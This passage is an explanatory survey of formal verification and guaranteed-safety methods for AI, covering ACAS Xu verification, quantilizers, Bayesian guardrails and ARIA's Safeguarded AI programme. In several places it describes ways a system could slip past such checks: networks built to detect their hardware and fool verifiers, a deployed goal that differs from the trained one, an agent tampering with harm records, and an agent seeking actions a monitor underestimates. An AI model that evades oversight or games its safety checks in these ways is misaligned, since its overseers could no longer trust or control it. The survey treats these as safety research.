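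The filter works only if the system finishes computing. An agent that keeps calling a language model may never stop, so Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps. They write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true with a fixed step limit, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input, but it isn't true of every program that always halts. For example, a program could take a number n, run X for n steps, and output "dive" if X has halted by then and "climb" otherwise. This program halts for every n, but deciding whether it ever outputs "dive" would again solve the halting problem.

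Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and someone could in principle check all their states. Melo and colleagues reply that a megabit of memory already has 2^1,000,000 states, too many to check in practice. The amount of computation needed is also the main obstacle with trained networks. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size. But if the input consists of five 32-bit values, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 5 × 10³¹ years.

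### Collision warnings from a small network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used methods based on POMDPs to compute the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks, each with five inputs, that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

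Each network takes as input the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

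Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead proved properties for whole ranges of inputs. Each network has 300 nodes in six hidden layers. A node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a *ReLU*, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Fixing which nodes are positive would reduce the network to linear equations, and standard software could then quickly check whether any input violates the property. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

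Reluplex avoids checking every combination of positive and negative cases. It searches for an input that violates the property while temporarily letting some nodes break the ReLU rule, and repairs those nodes one at a time. It considers a node's positive and negative cases separately only after repairing that node five times. Doing this for about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to determine the states of the others.

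Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| In a specified range of encounters with the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
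| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Unfinished for the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

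Simulations had already suggested a mismatch between the network and the original table. The counterexample to the last property confirmed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, for a given ReLU network, whether any input in a stated range produces an output in another stated range. As in the hardness proofs for planning, the argument encodes a list of clauses. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", the network computes

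1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃))

This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, so it can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

The proof also has to exclude fractions, because setting every variable to 1/2 would satisfy any clause. The formula printed in the paper doesn't exclude them. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, for a very small ε, but this sum is 0 at x = 1/2, so 1/2 is allowed. An easy fix is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 for every variable x, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

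### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification programs have become much faster since Reluplex and now compete every year. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 programs and allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about ACAS Xu. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 by proof and the rest by counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competitors voted on which sets of questions to include, so this 94% success rate doesn't apply to neural networks in general.

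The best verifiers pass ranges of numbers through the network. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so this method gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. Splitting the range at x = 0 gives a bound of 1 on each half. A verifier repeats such splits until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out.

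The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, but some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel. Two *vision transformers*, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 weights each because the researchers who proposed them had shrunk them to make verification feasible. For these two, the question was whether changing each pixel of a particular image by at most 1/255 of the brightness range could change the network's answer. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than two million times as many as either vision transformer.

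Verification still takes a lot of computation, even for networks trained to make it easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN could not decide 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers within 1,000 seconds each. One of the classifiers labelled 84% of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under small changes to the image for only 66%.

Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which finished second, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers that report that a property holds to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

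### From the network to the flight

As with the cruise control, these proofs cover the network's choice but not the effects of that choice. Here the effects also depend on later advisories, which may come from a different network. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that following the advisories avoids collisions.

A property may also describe safety poorly. One of the ten properties stated that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

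One set of questions in the 2026 competition does include the vehicle's motion. It combines a controller with a small network that approximates how a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moves. The task is to determine whether the controller keeps the quadrotor stable.

### When rounding defeats a proof

Many verification methods treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore give different outputs on two machines that add the same numbers in different orders.

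Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in their own program but conceded that this didn't guarantee correct results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can make verifiers give wrong results. They found inputs to an already trained network that violated a property a verifier had reported as true. They also constructed networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results.

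More careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds on the exact mathematical output are correct. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that these bounds don't cover the output of the deployed network, which has rounding errors of its own. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks defeated every verifier they tested. The attack requires a network designed for it, so it matters most when the user doesn't trust the network's supplier.

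Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. In the 2026 competition, if an input violated a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found it got full points, but a program that claimed to have proved the property could also get full points.

### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Robustness proofs usually cover small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead tried to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

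There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can check them all, but a fifth number would multiply the count by 64. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out a network's algorithm from its weights. Each of these networks has one *attention head*, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, so 50 gets about 41 times as much as 47. The network then outputs the number with the most weight.

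A proof here has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular network, and this record makes up nearly all of the proof's length.

Because attention takes an average, the network handles a mixture of smaller numbers correctly if it handles each of them correctly on its own. For the sequence 50, 12, 30, 7, it is enough to check the sequences that end in 7 and otherwise contain only 50s and 12s, only 50s and 30s, or only 50s and 7s, with at least one 50 in each. So the proof only has to cover combinations of up to three different numbers. Even shorter proofs avoid going through all of these combinations by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately and assuming that all the worst cases happen together.

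| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Separate worst cases, with averages taken out first | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases only | 2 million | 34.9% |

Taking out averages helps because the terms of a sum may not all reach their lowest values at the same time. Suppose a score is the sum of y and 10 − y, with y between 0 and 10. Each term can be as low as 0, so minimizing them separately gives a lower bound of 0, although the sum is always 10. Moving the predictable part of one term into the other before minimizing avoids this gap.

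Some of the shortest proofs replaced part of the network with a simplified version of the mechanism. For proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher when this version matched the network's weights more closely. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest that the tightness of a bound could measure how well researchers understand a network.

But small unexplained errors can make a bound useless. The weight that attention gives to each number depends on a product of four matrices. A simple pattern, "larger numbers get more weight", accounts for nearly all of that product, so replacing the product with the pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying takes less computation, but the bound must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which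 made the guarantee on accuracy trivial.

Suppose 10,000 small errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1 in size. A proof that uses only the size of each error can only show that the sum is at most 100 in size. In a network with many layers, the gap between the proven bound and the actual error can grow from one layer to the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, in which case a short proof may not exist.

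### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, is developing an alternative to worst-case proofs. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a way to formalise *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 10,000 errors, such an argument gives a typical sum of 1. Unlike the result of a valid proof, this estimate may need revision, and it has to rise if someone notices that the errors tend to have the same sign.

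*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of this kind on networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers. The method estimates a network's average output over random inputs. The usual way to do this is to run the network on many inputs and average the results, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

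The ARC researchers never run the network on samples. To see how this can work, suppose the value entering a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method works as follows:

1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by its *cumulants*. These are the averages, the covariances (how pairs of values vary together) and higher-order numbers that measure departures from a normal distribution.
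2. Calculate how each layer changes these numbers, using an approximation for the ReLUs.
3. At the last layer, read off the average.

Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 nodes has a table of about 65,000 covariances, and the full table for the next order has about 16.8 million entries. Compressing these tables makes the method competitive.

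Let n be the number of nodes per layer and ε the typical error. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest method takes time of order n/ε² if ε is at most about 1/n. The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the activation functions are polynomials instead of ReLUs. In experiments with ReLU networks that had four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computation limits, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

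The advantage grew as the event became rarer. Sampling takes about a billion runs on average to produce one one-in-a-billion failure, while a calculation can estimate the probability without observing any failures. ARC hopes developers can eventually use such estimates during training to make catastrophic failures much less likely.

The evidence is still far from supporting that use. The theorem bounds the error averaged over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network may be far off. The researchers used their estimates to train a network to imitate a random one, but the theorem doesn't cover trained networks. Training gives the weights structure that random weights lack, which could make the approximations inaccurate. The method also needs a formal description of the inputs, which exists for a board game or a simulator but not for everything people might type into a chatbot.

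### Behaviour and goals

None of these results identifies a network's goal or shows that it has one. An ACAS Xu network that always advises "strong right" in some range of encounters has that property whether we describe it as trying to avoid collisions or as imitating a table. If a proved rule covers every input and everything the designer cares about, the network's goal makes no practical difference, because the network can't break the rule.

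A network's goal matters on inputs where the proof does not guarantee correct behavior. Melo and colleagues discuss the possibility that a network pursues the intended objective during training and a different one after deployment. Such a network might misbehave only on rare inputs. The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy allows wrong answers on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and even a guarantee of 99.99% would allow about 1,700. A robustness proof covers every input near a chosen one but usually no others.

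Compact proofs come closest to showing what happens inside a network, because a short proof with a tight bound is evidence that researchers understand the mechanism. If they could describe how a network represents and pursues a goal, they might be able to test that description in the same way. So far they have written such proofs only for networks that pick the largest of a few numbers, and the theorems are only about accuracy. ARC's estimates of the probability of a harmful output don't require anyone to identify a goal, but someone has to define that output formally first.

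## Bounds on harm in the world: quantilizers and guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network's outputs doesn't show how those outputs affect people, so some researchers have tried to prove limits on the harm itself. Every such guarantee depends on something from outside mathematics and is only as reliable as that input, which might be a record of how much harm people do at the same task or a list of theories that includes the true one.

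### The best action by the wrong goal

Suppose the van's utility function depends only on what time the blood samples arrive. The fastest route crosses a school playing field and scores 100. A complete utility function would subtract 200 for the danger to children, so the route's true value is −100. A better planner makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find this route. The designer can forbid driving across playing fields, but that doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

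Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, suggested an agent that doesn't look for the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents her *quantilizer* as a formal version of Simon's satisficing. It needs a *base distribution* γ, which gives the probability of each action when someone reasonably trustworthy is choosing. Here γ could describe the routes that human drivers take. A q-quantilizer works as follows:

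1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base distribution.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the drivers. As q approaches 0, it comes to resemble a maximiser.

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) ≥ 0. Because the agent draws from a share q of the base distribution, it can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives

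expected harm of the q-quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Suppose drivers cross the playing field once in 100,000 trips, doing 200 points of harm each time, and do no other harm. Their expected harm is 0.002 points per trip. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 crosses the field once in 1,000 trips, so its expected harm is 0.2, exactly 100 times as much. A maximiser crosses it every trip, so its expected harm is 200. If drivers score 80 on average and the best 1% of their trips average 95, the quantilizer's expected score is 94.8 after subtracting the harm.

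This bound doesn't depend on a world model. Even if the agent's estimates of utility were nonsense, it would be at most 100 times as likely as the drivers to take any given action. But the designer has to know how much harm the drivers cause.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee, as *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains. Suppose the designer knows only that the drivers' expected harm is at most k. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the drivers do, all the harm might come from that action, and the expected harm could exceed k/q. To guarantee k/q, a strategy must therefore respect the same cap as the quantilizer. It gets the highest expected score within that cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, as a quantilizer does.

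A smaller q raises both the score and the bound on harm. With q = 0.0001, the van could score at most 100, and the bound on harm would be 20, so the guaranteed value would be at most 80. Carey concludes that quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average.

Developers of language models already do something that looks similar when they train from human feedback. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, as *Explained simply quantilizers* notes. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each output's probability. Limiting this average is much weaker than limiting every action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, but another policy with the same divergence could cross the playing field on 46% of trips.

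### Searching less as a safety measure

A simpler agent draws n actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest expected utility. The harm from that action can't exceed the total harm from all n, which averages n times the expected harm of a single draw. So this method multiplies expected harm by at most n. With n = 100, the guarantee is the same as for q = 0.01.

Drawing more samples takes more computation, so the agent's safety guarantee gets weaker as it computes more. With 100 samples, the van crosses the playing field on about one trip in 1,000. With a million samples, the crossing is almost always among them, and the van takes it on 99.995% of trips. A designer who doubts the utility function therefore has a reason to limit the agent's computing time even when more is available.

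*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses this method for language models, where a learned *reward model* scores each response. No method has enough information to compete with the ideal policy if there are too few samples, but too many samples will include rare responses that the reward model scores far too highly. In general, the regret scales with ε^(2/3), where ε measures the reward model's error, so reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the regret only by a factor of 100. The guarantee is tighter if the ideal policy never makes a response much more likely than the original model does.

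Sampling also limits what the agent can achieve. To find an action as good as the best one in a trillion, it needs about a trillion samples. A system that designs new drugs would have to search more directly, and then its choices would no longer be samples from human behaviour. Someone would have to train it to reproduce the right probabilities, and according to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than a practical one. That seems right for the exact version, though the best of a hundred samples is easy to compute.

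### When a hundred times human harm is too much

The bound is relative, so it may permit a lot of harm. Suppose human drivers cause a fatal crash once in ten million trips. The quantilizer's bound allows one in 100,000. If a thousand vans each make one trip a day, human drivers would cause a fatal crash about every 27 years, while the quantilizer could cause one every hundred days without exceeding its bound.

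The bound is even less useful if ordinary actions have large effects that the utility function omits. Suppose each trip does 50 points of unseen harm and 50 points of unseen good. The drivers do no net damage, but a quantilizer may keep the harm and lose the good, and its bound on harm is 5,000 points. Carey points out that if unseen effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If instead the worst possible unseen harm is 3 points, the van might as well maximise, because it can't do worse than 100 − 3 = 97.

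Repeated decisions cause another problem. Suppose the agent quantilizes separately on each of ten days, with q = 0.01. If the harms add up, the total is still at most 100 times the drivers'. But some harm comes only from a combination of choices. An old bridge might survive one crossing a week but collapse after ten crossings in ten days. Quantilizing each day separately can make a particular ten-day sequence up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. To keep that factor at 100, the agent has to quantilize over whole ten-day plans, which makes it less effective. If daily scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best 1% of ten-day plans gain only about a third as much per day as the best 1% of single-day choices.

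A quantilizer might also hand its decisions to a maximiser, since that is an effective way to score well. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if its base distribution makes such delegation very unusual. But if drivers follow a maximising route planner on one trip in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so on one in ten.

### Bounding the probability of harm under an unknown theory

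A quantilizer's bound applies to the average over its choices and doesn't identify the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the probability of harm from each proposed action, so that a *guardrail* can block any action whose bound is too high.

They start with a list of theories about the world. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations, and to harm after any given action. Bayes' rule turns the theories' initial (*prior*) probabilities into *posterior* probabilities as data arrives. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members' predictions are averaged, the others may outvote that member. Following the most worried member is safe, but any large committee will include someone who predicts harm from every action. So they let a theory veto an action only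 if the theory is still plausible enough.

The rule is to rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Let P be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α < δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

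true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The proof uses the fact that the true theory generates the data, so 1 divided by its posterior probability does not increase on average. A positive quantity like this has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to profit from a fair bet. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below δP. In that case, the true theory always stays on the list, because the combined probability in the rule is never more than 1.

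Suppose ten theories about avalanches on the mountain pass started out equally probable, and the data has eliminated seven. The other three disagree about today's risk:

| Posterior probability of the theory | Its probability of an avalanche today |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 8% | 2% |
| 2% | 30% |

The average risk is 0.85%, so a guardrail that uses the average and blocks anything above 1% allows the trip. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so all three theories still count toward the bound. The bound is 30%, so a guardrail that uses it blocks the trip. If the most pessimistic theory is wrong, this guardrail may have kept the van off the faster road unnecessarily.

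This caution grows with the number of theories. If a million theories start out equally probable, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a theory with a posterior probability of one in ten million can still block an action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

A simpler theorem applies when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough draws, the guardrail can use the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how many draws are enough, and an agent that learns as it acts rarely gets independent data.

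Both results assume that the true theory is on the list, so Appel and Kosoy's objection that the physical world is too large to describe exactly applies to them too. The calculation also takes a lot of computation. If the theories differ in 1,000 yes-or-no details, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and the guardrail has to find the alarming ones before each action. Bengio and colleagues hope to train a neural network to estimate the posterior. This would bring back the problem of the wrong goal, because an agent might learn to find dangerous actions whose risk the network underestimates.

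The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts harm itself and another predicts *recorded* harm, so that they agree until someone interferes with the record. After the first successful tampering, the evidence favours the second theory. Before then, both theories will probably still be on the list if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

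### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) places this kind of guardrail in a larger family of designs. A *guaranteed safe* AI system has a world model that predicts the effects of its outputs, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a proof or numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The system itself can be a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

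The authors grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
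| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a reliable bound whose proof people can read and check |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, which requires a bound that holds after finite computation. A designer can combine different levels in one system, for example by modelling a sensor precisely and the people nearby roughly. For people, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and verifying that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set, much as Appel and Kosoy's incomplete models do.

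Specifications are hardest to write for general-purpose systems. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, the specification has to define harm, which depends on many facts about the person receiving the advice. The designer could require only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Dennis and colleagues proved this type of property about their vehicles, whose programs keep a list of beliefs that a checker can read. A language model has no such list. The designer could also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, but a system that optimises hard for fewer complaints may find ways to reduce them without reducing harm.

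### From a specification to a probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small game with all three components. A gambling machine has ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, some of which add one point each to its average payout. The agent doesn't know which features count, so the world model consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, one for each possible combination. Each payout also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The specification is that no payout may exceed a threshold of about 4 points, because the machine would explode. An agent that seeks high payouts therefore tends to choose the dangerous levers.

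The verifier calculates the probability of an explosion before each pull. If a theory predicts an average payout of 2 for a lever, the noise has to add at least two standard deviations to cause an explosion, which has a probability of 2.3%. If a theory predicts an average of 4, the probability is 50%. Suppose the theories that predict 2 have a combined posterior of 95%, and a single theory that predicts 4 has the other 5%. The average risk is then 4.7%, while the cautious bound is 50%. With a limit of 10% per pull, a guardrail based on the average allows the lever and the cautious one blocks it.

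Even a 10% risk of explosion per pull is high. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, and if every pull carried that risk, the machine would explode in 93% of games.

In 10,000 simulated games, the cautious guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few levers, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the guardrail based on the average. The theorem's guarantee holds only if α is below 1/1,024, the prior probability of each theory. Above that threshold, the guardrail still usually overestimated risk, but when α was large it usually underestimated the risk of levers with a 50% chance of an explosion. So no setting of α in this game was clearly both useful and provably safe, even though the true theory was on the list and a computer could go through all 1,024.

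The result also depends on how long the model remains accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier that has proved a plan safe for n steps, using a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000. A 99% guarantee over a million steps would require an ε of about one in a hundred million.

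### Whether anyone can supply the model

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the threats that matter most. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of a system that diagnoses diseases, whose world model would have to describe the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a deliberately reduced set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are much more complicated. A model also needs data about the current state of what it describes. When researchers at Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, the images took up 1.4 petabytes.

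Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. It can, but with enough uncertainty the bound on the probability of harm approaches 100% and the verifier rejects everything. They also argue that an AI system can't reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans unless accurate models of the world are possible. However, a safety proof has to cover every way of doing harm, so it needs a broader model than an attacker needs to carry out one plan. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build such models, though the assumptions can still be false.

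Bridges illustrate the disagreement. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, without proving that any bridge would stand.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, respond to the difficulty by choosing easier tasks. They would design systems so that proofs about them are feasible, rather than try to verify existing ones. Their examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens. The synthesiser's specification can be a list of forbidden sequences, so proving that the machine meets it doesn't require predicting what a virus does in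 the body. But the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. Proving that the machine can never make anything harmful would again require a model of human biology.

The same applies to software. A program can come with a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it never harms another system is much harder. An ordinary-looking message from the program might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, so the world model used in the proof would have to include that server's code.

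A correct proof about a machine's design may not apply to the physical machine. As with the FM9001 processor, someone has to check that the chips match the design, and also that nobody has altered them. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose building larger systems from simple components that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. That would make inspection easier, but someone would still have to inspect the components. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet also can't easily tell whether a published proof is about the program that is answering them.

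### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas covered here that has a published budget. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists £59 million in funding. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies each output before it takes effect.

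The plan has since changed. In June 2025, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed an £18 million call for a single team to lead the programme's machine-learning work. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, programme director Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools because AI had advanced faster than expected. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in 2027.

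The tools, which were still goals in May 2026, include a common language for models that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks, and a database that can refuse entries without a valid proof. Existing successes are narrower. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues cite verified translation between programming languages for simple programs without side effects, but the general problem was still unsolved when they wrote.

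When ARIA reorganised its research portfolio in August 2026, *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the research area Dalrymple had defined in 2023, became part of a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says the original remit continues in full and no active funding was affected. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists Safeguarded AI among the programmes still open to applications. The reorganisation changed the programme's direction much less than the earlier decision to stop relying on international agreement about gatekeepers did.

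### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI could take over much of the specialised labour of writing proofs about software. An AI system that writes proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the result. By 2026, Ammann was planning for fleets of AI agents that write proofs in parallel, possibly several orders of magnitude larger than any before. Producing proofs therefore looks much less likely to be a permanent obstacle than it did in 2024.

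Machines can also search for *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. For a swinging pendulum with friction, the total energy is a certificate. It keeps falling while the pendulum moves, so we know, without simulating every swing, that the pendulum must eventually come to rest. Finding such a function by hand is hopeless for a neural network that controls a power grid, but a second network may be able to learn one. A verifier then has to check that the function behaves as required in every state the model allows.

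None of this makes the specification correct. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Suppose a verified system takes 100 days of work, 90 on proofs and 10 on the model and specification. If the proofs took no time, the work would still take 10 days, and the only way to shorten it further would be to spend less time on the model and specification.

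Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with that decision too, by proposing specifications, criticising them, and constructing cases where two candidates give different results. A person can often judge a concrete case more easily than a formula. This should catch many mistakes, but someone still has to recognise a bad result, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. ARIA's programme treats the acceptable level of risk as a question for the people affected, and is looking for ways to combine their preferences.

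Proofs that are easy to produce should therefore help most where a good specification already exists. Translating an old program into a safer language is a promising case, because the old program defines what the new one should do. But if the old program gives the wrong dose for a child, a provably equivalent new program will give the same wrong dose.
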